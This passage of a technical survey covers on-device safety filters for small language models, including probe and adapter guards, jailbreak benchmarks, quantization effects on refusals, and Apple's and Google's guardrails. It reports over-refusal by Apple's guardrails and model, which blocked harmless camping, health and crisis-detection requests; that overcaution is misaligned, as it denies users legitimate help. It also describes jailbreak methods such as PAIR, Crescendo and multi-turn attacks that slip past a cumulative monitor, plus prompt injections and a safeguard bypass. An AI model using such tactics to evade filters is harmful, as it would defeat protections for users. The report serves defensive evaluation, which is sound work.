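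### GUARD-SLM: reading the activations as they are

A cheaper option is to leave the model's weights alone and classify the activations it produces anyway. GUARD-SLM, the single-pass filter by Mia and colleagues, uses a support vector machine for this, a classifier that compares a new case with stored examples. Each case is a list of 4,096 numbers, the last token's activations at one layer. For two such lists, u and v, the similarity is

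K(u, v) = exp(−γ × squared distance between u and v)

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The classifier adds up the similarities, counting those to harmful examples on one side and those to harmless examples on the other. If the harmful side wins, the system refuses.

The data consisted of 94,320 prompts: 52,000 harmless, 32,490 plainly harmful, and 9,830 jailbreaks from nine attack methods. On Llama 2, with harmful requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate fell to zero for eight methods and to 0.74% for the ninth. With SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of each prompt, the rate reached 35% for one attack.

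A classifier reading only the first of Llama 2's 32 layers caught every jailbreak from eight of the nine methods, but just 53% of plainly harmful requests. By the seventeenth layer, it caught 99.5% of those requests. After one layer, a model has done little to process a request's meaning, so the classifier was probably recognizing the wrapping that each attack puts around a request. Its training data included all nine kinds of wrapping, so the near-perfect results might not extend to new kinds of attack.

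Mia and colleagues do not publish the system's false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Llama 2 was also fairly easy to protect. Instructions to put safety before helpfulness kept every attack's success rate below 4% and added 202 tokens to each prompt.

GUARD-SLM adds little memory use or computation. It needs no extra tokens or second model, but its classifier has to store examples. If it kept a tenth of the training prompts, they would take up about 77 MB at 16 bits. Comparing a prompt with all of them would take about 0.1 billion operations, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion for a single token. The researchers measured an average time of 0.43 seconds on data-centre and workstation graphics processors. They tested the defence only on models with about 7 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the phone model in the example.

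Results from smaller models are less encouraging. Elesedy and colleagues also trained a plain linear classifier on each model's final activations, without adapting any weights. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect filter. On Llama 3, the linear classifier scored 0.77 and LoRA-Guard about 0.90. On TinyLlama, the scores were 0.62 and 0.88, so the gap was about twice as large on the smaller model. These figures are a reason to doubt that a probe like Anthropic's, which works well on a much larger model, would do as well on a phone. The evidence is only partial, because Anthropic's probe reads every layer and looks for a narrower range of harms.

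### A guard, a probe and an adapter on the same model

In November 2026, a successor to LoRA-Guard removed most of the delay. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, call it ToRA. It checks each token of the reply while the protected model is writing:

1. The lower half of the model runs once, as usual.
2. Halfway up, the computation splits. One branch continues through the original weights to choose the next token. The other goes through the same weights plus a LoRA adapter and produces a probability of harm.
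3. The processor fetches each shared weight from memory once and uses it for both branches.
4. The checking branch reuses the model's stored results for earlier tokens, so it needs no growing working memory of its own.

If the probability passes a threshold, the reply stops. A processor serving only one user can do the extra arithmetic while it waits for weights to load.

The training data came from seven public collections, with about 110,000 labelled prompts and 102,000 labelled replies. The researchers also labelled points inside each reply as safe or harmful. When they trained the adapter only on labels for complete texts, it caught 20% of harmful replies while they were being generated, compared with 83.5% with the extra labels. For most of the harmful replies, an existing guard model had marked the token where the harm began. These marks mainly sped up detection. In a trial without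 them, the adapter still caught 85% of harmful replies but typically took 25 tokens to react.

ToRA was compared with a separate guard, the 0.6-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, and with a probe from the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). The probe reads the model's activations to monitor the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk of invented facts. The protected model also had 0.6 billion parameters, and all three filters ran on an A6000, a workstation graphics processor.

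| | Separate guard | Probe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on replies | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| Average F1 on prompts | 84.6 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| Harmful replies caught, threshold set for 5% false alarms | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Harmful replies caught, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Added time per token | 86% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Added memory for a long conversation | 2 GB | 6 MB | 9 MB |

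The adapter was as accurate as the guard and nearly as fast as the probe. It also reacted a little sooner, typically five tokens after the harm began, compared with seven for the other two. To check whether the adapter itself made the difference, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained their own probe on the same data. It scored 72.5 on replies, while an adapter trained the same way scored 81.5. This supports LoRA-Guard's finding that a small model's unmodified activations contain less usable information about harm.

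The overhead comparison is somewhat unfair to the separate guard, because that guard was as large as the model it protected. If the same guard protected a 3-billion-parameter model, it would add about a fifth to the weights that the phone must fetch for each token, so the delay would probably be closer to 20% than to 86%. ToRA's accuracy with a model of that size is unknown.

False alarm rates are hard to determine even in the laboratory. The researchers set the thresholds on one group of harmless replies so that each filter would flag at most 5% of them. On harmless replies from BeaverTails, the separate guard flagged 8.6%, ToRA 8.3% and the probe 4.8%. At the stricter setting, all three flagged less than 2% of harmless replies, but the two better filters missed about 40% of harmful ones. Anthropic tests its filters at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, where these filters would presumably miss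 many more.

### Choosing between a separate and a built-in filter

A separate filter works with any language model, including one that the filter's developer cannot inspect. A built-in filter needs the protected model's weights or activations. A phone maker has these for its own model, but an app developer who only sends prompts to someone else's model does not and would have to use a separate filter.

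A built-in filter adds only a few megabytes, but it stops being reliable when the model it is built into changes, so the developer has to retrain it for each new version. The training takes little compute. Elesedy and colleagues trained the TinyLlama filter on two graphics cards, and ToRA has only 2.4 million weights to adjust. Testing each retrained filter against attacks could easily take more work than training it.

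New rules can require retraining too. LoRA-Guard can detect only the categories it was trained on, whereas Llama Guard receives its list of forbidden categories along with each text, so in principle a developer can change the rules by editing the list.

### What still needs a phone

LoRA-Guard, GUARD-SLM and ToRA all ran on models with 16-bit weights. Phones usually run models with weights rounded to 4 bits, which changes the activations that a built-in filter reads. Retraining the filter on the 4-bit model might solve this, much as fine-tuning with the rounding applied restored the performance of Meta's compressed Llama Guard, but that would need testing.

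Quantization could also remove part of ToRA's speed advantage. At 4 bits, the phone fetches a quarter as much data for each token but does about as much arithmetic, so the checking branch has less waiting time to use. Zibakhsh and colleagues calculate that the branch adds 41% to the model's arithmetic in a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. On the A6000, almost all of that fitted into the waiting time. On a phone, the extra arithmetic would use energy and produce heat even if the user noticed no delay.

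The low delay also depends on software. ToRA uses custom routines for graphics processors. With ordinary methods, running the two branches together added 15% to 21% to the time per token, and running them one after the other added about 51%. A phone's NPU would need its own version of those routines, and the phone's software would have to let a filter read or branch off from the model's activations.

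## How small local models and their filters hold up under attack

A phone's filter must block more attacks when the model behind it is easier to jailbreak. Several research teams have attacked whole local systems, some with filters and some without.

### Fifty-nine small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, from Zhejiang University, reports the largest test. The researchers attacked 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and two larger models for comparison. They used 70 harmful questions and twelve methods, the simplest of which was asking the question directly. The others included searches for gibberish suffixes, prompts that people had written and shared, the multi-turn attack Crescendo, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request.

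The attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 36 of the 59 models. Twenty-two models answered more than half of the questions when the researchers asked them directly.

| Model | Parameters | Just asking | PAIR | Crescendo | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 14% | 37% | 54% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 21% | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 27% | 73% | 49% | 39% |
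| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 23% | 73% | 39% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| StableLM 2 | 1.6 billion | 76% | 84% | 46% | 68% |
| StableLM 2 | 12 billion | 19% | 76% | 40% | 51% |

Across the 59 small models, size had almost no relationship with the average jailbreak success rate. The rank correlation was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Qwen3 did no better with 14 billion parameters than with 4 billion. The small StableLM usually complied with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Its 12-billion-parameter version refused most of these plain requests, but jailbreaks still worked on it about half the time.

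General ability mattered more. Models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, answered fewer plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71), but Crescendo succeeded against them more often (+0.54). A weak model tends to lose track of a long attack and reply with something irrelevant, which counts as a failed attack. This resistance will probably disappear as small models improve.

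Training choices also seem to affect how safe a small model is. Some developers add a stage called direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. MiniCPM-2B answered 19% of plain harmful requests before this stage and 46% after it, perhaps because the pairs rewarded helpfulness and contained few refusals. Distillation can also make a model less safe. Attacks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 29% of the time on average, compared with 7% and 2% for two similar models whose training data included reasoning about safety.

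The attack success rates overstate the danger in one respect, because a jailbroken small model may still contain little dangerous knowledge. Many answers from the weaker model families were repetitive and vague, and some TinyLlama models mostly restated generic phrases.

*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 small models and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters against five types of attack. Qwen2.5-3B answered under 1% of plain harmful requests, compared with 14% in the Zhejiang test, which used different questions and a different judge. Under jailbreaks, it answered 50%, the highest rate of the 16 models. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest, at 7%.

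Yi and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be safer, but in two of the model families they tested, the largest model was less safe than the smallest. The rate rose from 7% to 24% between the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and from 34% to 50% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

### What a guard model added

The Zhejiang researchers put Llama Guard 3-1B, which is about the right size for a phone, in front of all 59 models. It roughly halved the success rate of most attacks, but changed the rate by only 2% for SimpleAdaptive, which combines a long template with an optimized suffix.

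A perplexity filter had nearly the opposite strengths. This version scored the prompt in short windows, so one strange passage could trigger it even if the rest read normally. It stopped almost all of GCG's gibberish suffixes and worked well against SimpleAdaptive, but it did nothing against PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary text. A phone might do better with both filters than with either one alone.

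Another defence split the prompt's words into unusual tokens. It lowered the success rate of most attacks to about 20%, partly by making the models misunderstand the question. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. The defence would make models misunderstand ordinary questions in the same way.

The researchers also retrained three of the weakest models to resist the SimpleAdaptive attack. The attack's average success rate against them fell from 58% to 10%, and the retrained models need no extra computation on the device. The Crescendo attack still worked about as well as before.

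Yi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 with four models against two attacks, GCG and DeepInception. Without the guard, GCG succeeded on 20% to 80% of attempts, depending on the model, and DeepInception on 30% to 76%. With the guard checking prompts, GCG never succeeded and DeepInception succeeded at most 2% of the time.

These results don't reliably measure what a phone loses by running the smaller guard, because GCG is the only attack that both tests included, and the models and questions differed. Yi and colleagues also used the same 8-billion-parameter guard to judge whether an answer was harmful. If it missed a type of harm in the prompt, it might also have missed it in the answer, and the attack would have counted as a failure. Neither test included a false positive rate, so the larger guard may have blocked more harmless prompts too.

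### How quantization changes refusals

Most models that run on phones have been quantized, and the rounding can change which requests they refuse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common quantization methods. In seven of these, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while answer quality stayed about the same or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the change. Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop.

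Not every 4-bit format did this. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, has a format called Q4_K_M that never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

Other measurements are smaller or go the other way:

- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that AWQ at 4 bits raised the attack success rate from 29.8% to 42.4% on Llama 2 7B, and from 9.4% to 17.9% on Gemma 7B.
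- Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests at 16 bits and 19.0% at 4 bits. That is 13 more requests out of 300, which could be chance. An AWQ version fulfilled only 11.0%.
- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports changes of less than 5 points in the share of safe replies from models including Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.
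- In the Zhejiang tests, quantization made Qwen2.5 models slightly harder to jailbreak.

Very small models can become incoherent at low precision. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 fulfilled 57% of unsafe requests at 16 bits and 78% at 4 bits, but 42% of its 4-bit replies were incoherent.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for the disagreement. Kaya wanted to know whether any change to the weights as large as the rounding errors would affect refusals, or only that exact pattern of errors, and so built models with the weights

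W + a × E

where W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding errors. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, ½ halves the errors, and −1 reverses them. Other versions contained the same errors in shuffled order, or random noise of the same size.

The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% before rounding. Applying only half the rounding error reduced compliance by 5.8 points. Reversing the error seemed to increase compliance slightly, while shuffling it or replacing it with random error caused almost no change on average. The effect therefore depended mostly on the particular errors, so rounding the same model differently could have a different effect.

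The 4-bit version of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop did not come from better recognition of harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, its share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Two tests of Llama 3.2 3B gave opposite results. Kadadekar's GPTQ version refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's GPTQ version complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The two teams used different prompts and also rounded the model differently. A phone maker therefore can't rely on someone else's test of the same model and has to compare its own 4-bit version with the original. Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit version, but a 3-billion-parameter model takes up 3 GB at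 8 bits, twice as much as at 4.

### Repairing the damage

Developers can try to preserve refusals while they quantize. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, adjust the model before rounding it, so as to minimize

distance from the safety-trained model − 0.75 × distance from the model before that training

The first term keeps the answers close to those of the safety-trained model. The second penalizes drifting back towards the older model, counting only the tokens on which the two models differ most. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best ordinary method lowered the score on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, from 62.6 to 57.5. The new method reached 60.1, recovering about half of the loss. It took 26 minutes on one A100 for a 7-billion-parameter model, four minutes longer than the ordinary method, and it adds no delay when the model runs. SafetyBench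 does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues repair the model after quantization. They use the original model's responses to build training examples, then adjust only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores safety to the original level. *Q-realign* (2026) describes using the quantization step to restore refusals that earlier fine-tuning had weakened.

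Who quantizes the model also matters, because some methods fine-tune it on sample conversations as they compress it. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, AQLM, on Llama 2 7B. Harmful requests succeeded 18.5% of the time when the ten samples were harmless, and 77.4% when they were openly harmful. Someone who downloads a ready-made 4-bit model usually can't tell which samples were used.

### Six defences and what they assume

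In an August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences that anyone can add to a local model without retraining it. They ran the defences on a workstation with six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. These models are too large for ordinary phones, because even the smallest would take up 7 GB at 4 bits.

The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, with no gibberish. Before examining the results, which came to 13,800 records, the researchers wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and what the data should look like if that assumption were false. The table covers the five defences they tested on single prompts.

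| Defence | Assumption | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes the harmful request | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding some words and having the model fill them in removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording the prompt removes the attack | 16.0% |
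| Perplexity filter | Attacks read unlike normal text | 11.5% |

None of the defences helped much, and the patterns mostly matched the predictions. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, because the harmful meaning was spread throughout the text. The perplexity score never crossed its threshold in 3,000 records. When self-denoised smoothing hid words in a role-play prompt, the model could guess them from the remaining text and so rebuilt the attack.

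The choice of model mattered much more. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56.

Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make a model less safe, since SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. The evidence for this is weaker, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time and they made 30 such comparisons. The defence can't have caused some of the other increases. Gemma 4 answered none of the prompts without a defence and 5% with the perplexity filter, but a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model more likely to answer the rest. Differences of a few points in this audit may therefore be noise.

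The sixth defence was a monitor that follows a whole conversation. After each turn, it updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + evidence from this turn)

The monitor gives each turn a positive score if it looks more like part of an attack than like normal conversation, and a negative score otherwise. It adds up the scores and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. The attackers spread each request over four turns that looked harmless individually, so the total kept falling back towards zero.

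These attacks succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised no alarm in 88% of the successful ones. They worked 76% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all single-turn attacks, but only 5% of the time against OLMo 3.1. Pratap and colleagues give no success rate for the same attacks without the monitor, so its benefit is unknown, but with so few alarms it can't have been large.

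None of these failures came from too little computing power. SmoothLLM would have the same trouble with a role-play prompt in a data centre. The audit is therefore a reason to avoid these methods on phones, but it isn't evidence that phones are too weak to run filters. It didn't test guard models or output filters, which try to judge what a text means.

### Passing information between checks

Zhou and colleagues built SAFESHIELD, which they described in October 2026, around a model that a high-end phone could run, Qwen3-4B. They used existing types of filter and concentrated on how to connect them. A request goes through four stages:

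1. An input check applies written rules and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for jailbreaks. If it rejects the request, nothing else runs.
2. A classifier works out what the user wants and selects instructions for handling it, for example if the message suggests a risk of self-harm.
3. A search looks for relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model.
4. An output check looks for harmful content in the reply, and for claims that the passages don't support.

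On 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, Qwen3-4B alone gave 63 unsafe answers and the full system gave one. Without the input check, the system gave 27. Without the output check, it still gave only one, so the input check was the more effective of the two on this test. The full system also responded faster than the model alone, averaging 0.3 seconds instead of 2.5, because it stopped most of these requests before the model started writing.

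In another test, SAFESHIELD blocked 88% of harmful prompts, compared with 69% for the model alone, but it also blocked 10.5% of harmless ones, compared with 1.5%. At that rate, someone who sends fifty harmless messages a day would have about five blocked.

Zhou and colleagues then kept every filter but cut the connections between them. In one experiment, the input check still recorded which requests it rejected but no longer stopped those requests, and the share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

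The other experiment is more informative. Normally, the output check can read the passages that the model used for its answer. When the researchers withheld them from this check only, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of replies it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. Most of the blocked replies were good answers that the check could no longer confirm. This test measured support for factual claims, not resistance to jailbreaks, but Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem with jailbreaks at Anthropic, where an output classifier that never saw the question missed disguised replies. A phone maker may be able to improve a small filter by giving it more context, though the filter would need time to read it.

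### Is a phone-sized filter too weak?

The evidence suggests small filters are weaker but still useful. Llama Guard 3-1B stopped about half of the successful attacks in the Zhejiang tests. In one test, SAFESHIELD used a small classifier and some rules to stop nearly all the harmful requests. Many small models answer harmful questions without any jailbreak, so even a modest filter can prevent a lot of harmful answers. It is much less clear whether such a filter would stop a determined attacker, because these studies left out the hardest conditions.

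The attackers did not adapt their attacks to the filters. In the Zhejiang tests and those by Yi and colleagues, they used automated searches to find text that would get past the protected model, but did not search for text that would get past both the model and the guard. Pratap and colleagues used prompts already in circulation. An attacker who knew which filter a phone used would probably succeed more often than any of these figures suggest.

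Attacks spread over long conversations are another gap. The Zhejiang researchers did not test their prompt filters against Crescendo, one such attack, because the filters read one prompt at a time. SAFESHIELD also processes each request separately. A phone filter would need to handle Crescendo, which succeeded on 54% of questions with Phi-4-mini, one of the most resistant small models in the test.

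The results for other languages are mixed. The Zhejiang team found that small models rarely answered harmful questions in less common languages, because they didn't understand the questions. Yi and colleagues had more success with translated questions, with success rates of 26% on Phi-3.5-mini and 21% on Qwen2.5-3B. Filters will have to cover more languages as phone models do, but neither team reports how well a guard handled the translations.

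These studies also did not test large and small filters against attackers with the same time and tools. The closest evidence comes from tests on fixed sets of prompts. In Anthropic's comparison of five classifier sizes, for example, the larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. But fixed prompts don't show what happens when an attacker fails and tries again. A direct comparison would put each filter in front of the same small model, set every filter to the same false positive rate, and count how many attempts people needed to break each one.

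## What Apple and Google run on phones today

Apple and Google both ship phones that filter what users type and what the model answers, without a server. It is hard to tell how well these filters work, because the two companies publish little about their size, delay or detection rates. The available evidence is mostly documentation for app developers, a few outside tests, error messages, and complaints that Apple's filter blocked harmless text.

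### How Apple checks a request

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features built into Apple's phones, tablets and computers. Since iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's operating system, other companies' apps have been able to use the language model behind these features through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. The model has about 3 billion parameters. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes storing most of them at 2 bits each, which comes to roughly 0.75 GB, half the size of the 4-bit model in the earlier worked example.

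The compression lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4. Apple does not report how the compression affected the model's refusal rate, which Kadadekar found can fall even when quality does not.

Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, explains how the filter works. Apple calls the filter "guardrails". Suppose a diary app uses the model to ask people about their day:

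1. The developer writes standing instructions for the model, and the user types a message.
2. The guardrails check the instructions, the message and any calls the model makes to outside tools. Apple treats all of these as input.
3. If the input passes, the model writes a reply and the guardrails check that too, in case someone crafted a prompt to get past the input check.
4. If either check finds a problem, the app gets an error instead of a reply.

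The app's code receives the error as a "guardrailViolation", with a note that the text may contain sensitive or unsafe content. The developer decides what the user sees. Apple suggests ignoring the error if the user hadn't asked for anything, for example when the app was preparing an automatic suggestion. If the user did ask for something, Apple suggests explaining that the app can't process the request or offering an alternative.

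Apple leaves some of the safety work to developers, a problem Zhou and colleagues warned about for local deployment in general. It advises developers to put safety rules in the instructions, which it trained the model to follow over the user's prompt. Developers can also offer ready-made prompts instead of a free text box, and add a list of banned words or their own classifier.

Apple's guardrails cover many more subjects than Anthropic's weapons filters. Apple sorts sensitive content into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including hate speech, controversial topics and stereotypes. This broad coverage suits a small model that knows much less than a large model and that Apple doesn't intend as a general-purpose chatbot. Apple trained the guardrail models on examples in each language and had people try to break its features in each region.

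Apple can also add terms to an "overrides list" for special handling. A slur on the list might trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the phone from making a custom emoji. The list is quick to extend and takes almost no computation, but Nakka and colleagues found that keyword lists fail when someone rewords the request.

### The permissive setting

An app that summarizes news has to process articles about murders and wars, even though neither the user nor the model is doing anything harmful. Apple therefore offers a permissive setting for apps that transform existing text. In the Apple developer forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer described the setting as a way to turn the guardrails off for such tasks, but warned that the model might still refuse.

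The permissive setting works only when the app requests plain text. If the app requests structured output, such as a form with fields for a name and a date of birth, the default guardrails apply. The thread *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes how the developer of a snooker app ran into this on a test version of iOS 27. The guardrails blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", presumably because the player shares a surname with the US president. With the permissive setting, the model answered correctly in plain text, but the guardrails still blocked the structured output the app needed to fill in a player's profile card.

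The permissive setting also means that a developer can weaken Apple's filter for everyone who uses an app, without tampering with the phone.

### Clues to the filter's size

Apple's filter may have about 300 million parameters. In the forum thread *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, developers posted error logs containing the name of a missing component, which includes "instruct_300m.safety". Apple has not confirmed that "300m" means 300 million parameters. If it does, the component would take up about 150 MB at 4 bits per weight or 75 MB at 2 bits. Reading the worked example's 300-token prompt and 200-token reply once each would then take about 0.3 trillion operations, a tenth of what a 3-billion-parameter model needs to produce the reply.

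A filter of that size would be about twenty times as large as LiteLMGuard's classifier and roughly a third the size of Meta's compressed Llama Guard. It would be about the size of GLiGuard, which scored nearly as well as an 8-billion-parameter guard on public test collections. GLiGuard's scores show that a filter of that size can be fairly accurate, but they don't show whether Apple's is.

Another missing component had "safety_embedding_deny" in its name. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so this component may compare a prompt with stored examples of forbidden content. If it does, it could catch some rephrased requests that a list of words would miss.

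The logs also include a failure caused by a missing part of the filter. When one developer asked the model to find the time in "Go to gym at 7PM", the system couldn't find a safety component and reported a guardrail violation. Someone on the forum called this a bug and suggested steps to make the computer download the missing files. The system blocked a harmless request rather than answer without its filter, whereas Anthropic's contractor platforms kept answering with their bioweapon filters off. The missing files affected Macs and simulated iPhones, and two of the developers said their apps worked on real iPhones.

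### Google's filters in AICore

Google's model for phones is Gemini Nano. Android apps use it through AICore, a system service that manages the model, its updates and its safety filters. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes how Google combines training with filtering. Google first trains Gemini Nano to handle harmful requests safely, then adapts it to particular apps with LoRA.

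Elesedy and colleagues used LoRA to turn a model into a guard, whereas Google uses it to make the model better at an app's task. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so Google's fine-tuning includes safety examples from the app's own use, where applicable. AICore also filters both the prompt and the result before the app receives anything.

Zhang and Couque give the example of a keyboard that suggests replies to messages. The code that can read the conversation runs in an isolated part of the system and sends its request to Gemini Nano. The keyboard receives suggestions without direct access to the conversation. AICore applies the filters, so the keyboard's developer doesn't have to build or call them.

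Google's current developer documentation, *Gemini Nano*, still shows checks on input and output. It also describes newer uses, including multi-turn conversations and agents that call tools in a loop. An attacker could spread a harmful request over several turns, as in the Crescendo attack. AICore keeps no record of past requests, but the app can send earlier messages along with the new one, so an input filter could in principle check them together.

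Zhang and Couque write that the filters help keep out unsafe content without reducing quality, but they give no measurements. The complaints about Apple's guardrails are a reason to be cautious about this claim.

### Outside tests of Apple's safeguards

CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, tested Apple's on-device system in June 2025 on a Mac running the first test version of macOS 26. In CyCraft's *A First Look* (2025), the system scored 99.5% on 2,280 jailbreak prompts, the highest score in the comparison. A score of 100% would mean it resisted every prompt. A small model distilled from DeepSeek scored 98.6%, GPT-4.1 nano 95.7% and Llama 3.2 3B 92.9%.

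The 99.5% figure is an average rating of how well the system resisted, not the share of prompts it blocked. But the guardrails stopped most of the prompts before the model replied, which suggests the on-device filter had a real effect.

The ranking supports only limited conclusions, because CyCraft tested Apple's model together with its guardrails but compared it with models alone, not with other filtered systems. The prompts may also have been fairly easy or the scoring fairly lenient, since Llama 3.2 3B scored 92.9%, while attacks on the same model succeeded 39% of the time on average in the Zhejiang tests.

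CyCraft also tried 196 prompt injections, all of them user messages written to override the developer's instructions. Apple's system resisted 70.4% of them, barely more than Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 nano, which each resisted 69.5%. Llama 3.2 3B resisted 55.1%. A content filter may not help much against these attacks, because a user can tell a model to ignore its instructions without mentioning anything harmful.

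CyCraft reports no false positive rate, so its results don't show how much harmless text the guardrails blocked. Its scores also come from fixed prompts, and a system that does well on those may still be vulnerable to attackers who study it. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*, RSAC researchers reported that their attack on Apple's on-device safeguards succeeded in 76 of 100 trials, and Apple strengthened the safeguards in version 26.4 of its systems.

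### Harmless text that the guardrails blocked

Developers complained most in July 2025, after Apple released the third beta of iOS 26. In the forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, one developer wrote that the guardrails had blocked about 10% of requests before the update and blocked every request after it. Another saw errors on roughly half of prompts. Apple's sample trip-planning app failed every time it tried to write an itinerary.

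Some of the blocked requests were harmless. In the thread about restrictive guardrails, a developer working on a camping assistant reported that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to pitch a tent. Another developer got an error each time they asked for the capital of a real country, such as France, but the model responded to the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. Apple had fixed this by the next test version.

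Several developers noticed that the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. A filter normally gives the same result for identical text, so some of these errors may have come from the check on the model's output. The model words its reply differently each time, and only some versions may trigger the filter.

The complaints don't establish a false positive rate, because people rarely post on a forum to say that a filter worked, and many of these developers were using unfinished software. But a rate of 10% would be close to the rates measured for Meta's compressed guard in English and for SAFESHIELD.

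In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a talk on iOS 27, Apple said it had changed the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to block less ordinary text by mistake, and that it was making more such changes in iOS 27. Version 26.4 also strengthened protection against an attack. These two aims can conflict if a developer only moves a filter's threshold, but better training data or an added check can help with both.

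Developers have continued to complain. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, the developer of a published app wrote that requests that had worked a few weeks earlier began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. In the thread *Foundation Models*, developers using test versions of iOS 27 reported refusals of legitimate health and journaling prompts that had worked on iOS 26. These refusals came from the model itself, so loosening the guardrails would not fix them.

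A false alarm can also make an app less safe. One app for people who want to cut down on social media asks them why they want to open a social media app. Its developer wrote in *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* that many users have mental health difficulties, so the app has the model check whether the user seems to be in deep distress and shows crisis resources if so. The guardrails often block that request, and the app then gets no signal that the user may need help.

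The developer asked Apple for more specific errors. If the app could tell from the error that the reason was self-harm, it could show a helpline without the model's answer. However, detailed errors would also help attackers work out which check had stopped them.

Apple has less information for fixing such mistakes than a company that can study its production traffic. In the thread about restrictive guardrails, the Apple engineer asked developers to send in harmless prompts that had triggered an error, along with their language and region settings, which affect the guardrails' decisions. Apple can find blind spots from voluntary reports, but it can't use them to measure how often the filter makes mistakes across all users.

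### Sending harder requests to a server

Both companies expect some tasks to be beyond the phone's model. In iOS 27, apps can also use a larger Apple model on Private Cloud Compute, a data-centre system that Apple designed to keep requests private. Developers choose which model to use. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* recommends testing a feature with the on-device model first and moving to the server if the feature needs more reasoning or a longer context.

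The server model can handle 32,000 tokens at once. Apple's documentation gives a limit of about 4,000 for the on-device model, although one of Apple's code examples shows 8,192. With a 4,000-token limit, the 6,000-token document from the earlier example would have to be split into parts or sent to the server. The server model needs a connection, and each person can make only a limited number of requests a day. If the connection fails, Apple suggests trying the on-device model.

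An app can switch between the on-device and server models mid-conversation. In Apple's example, the on-device model analyses photos of origami, then the server model suggests new projects based on the whole exchange. Text first processed on the phone can therefore be sent to the server later.

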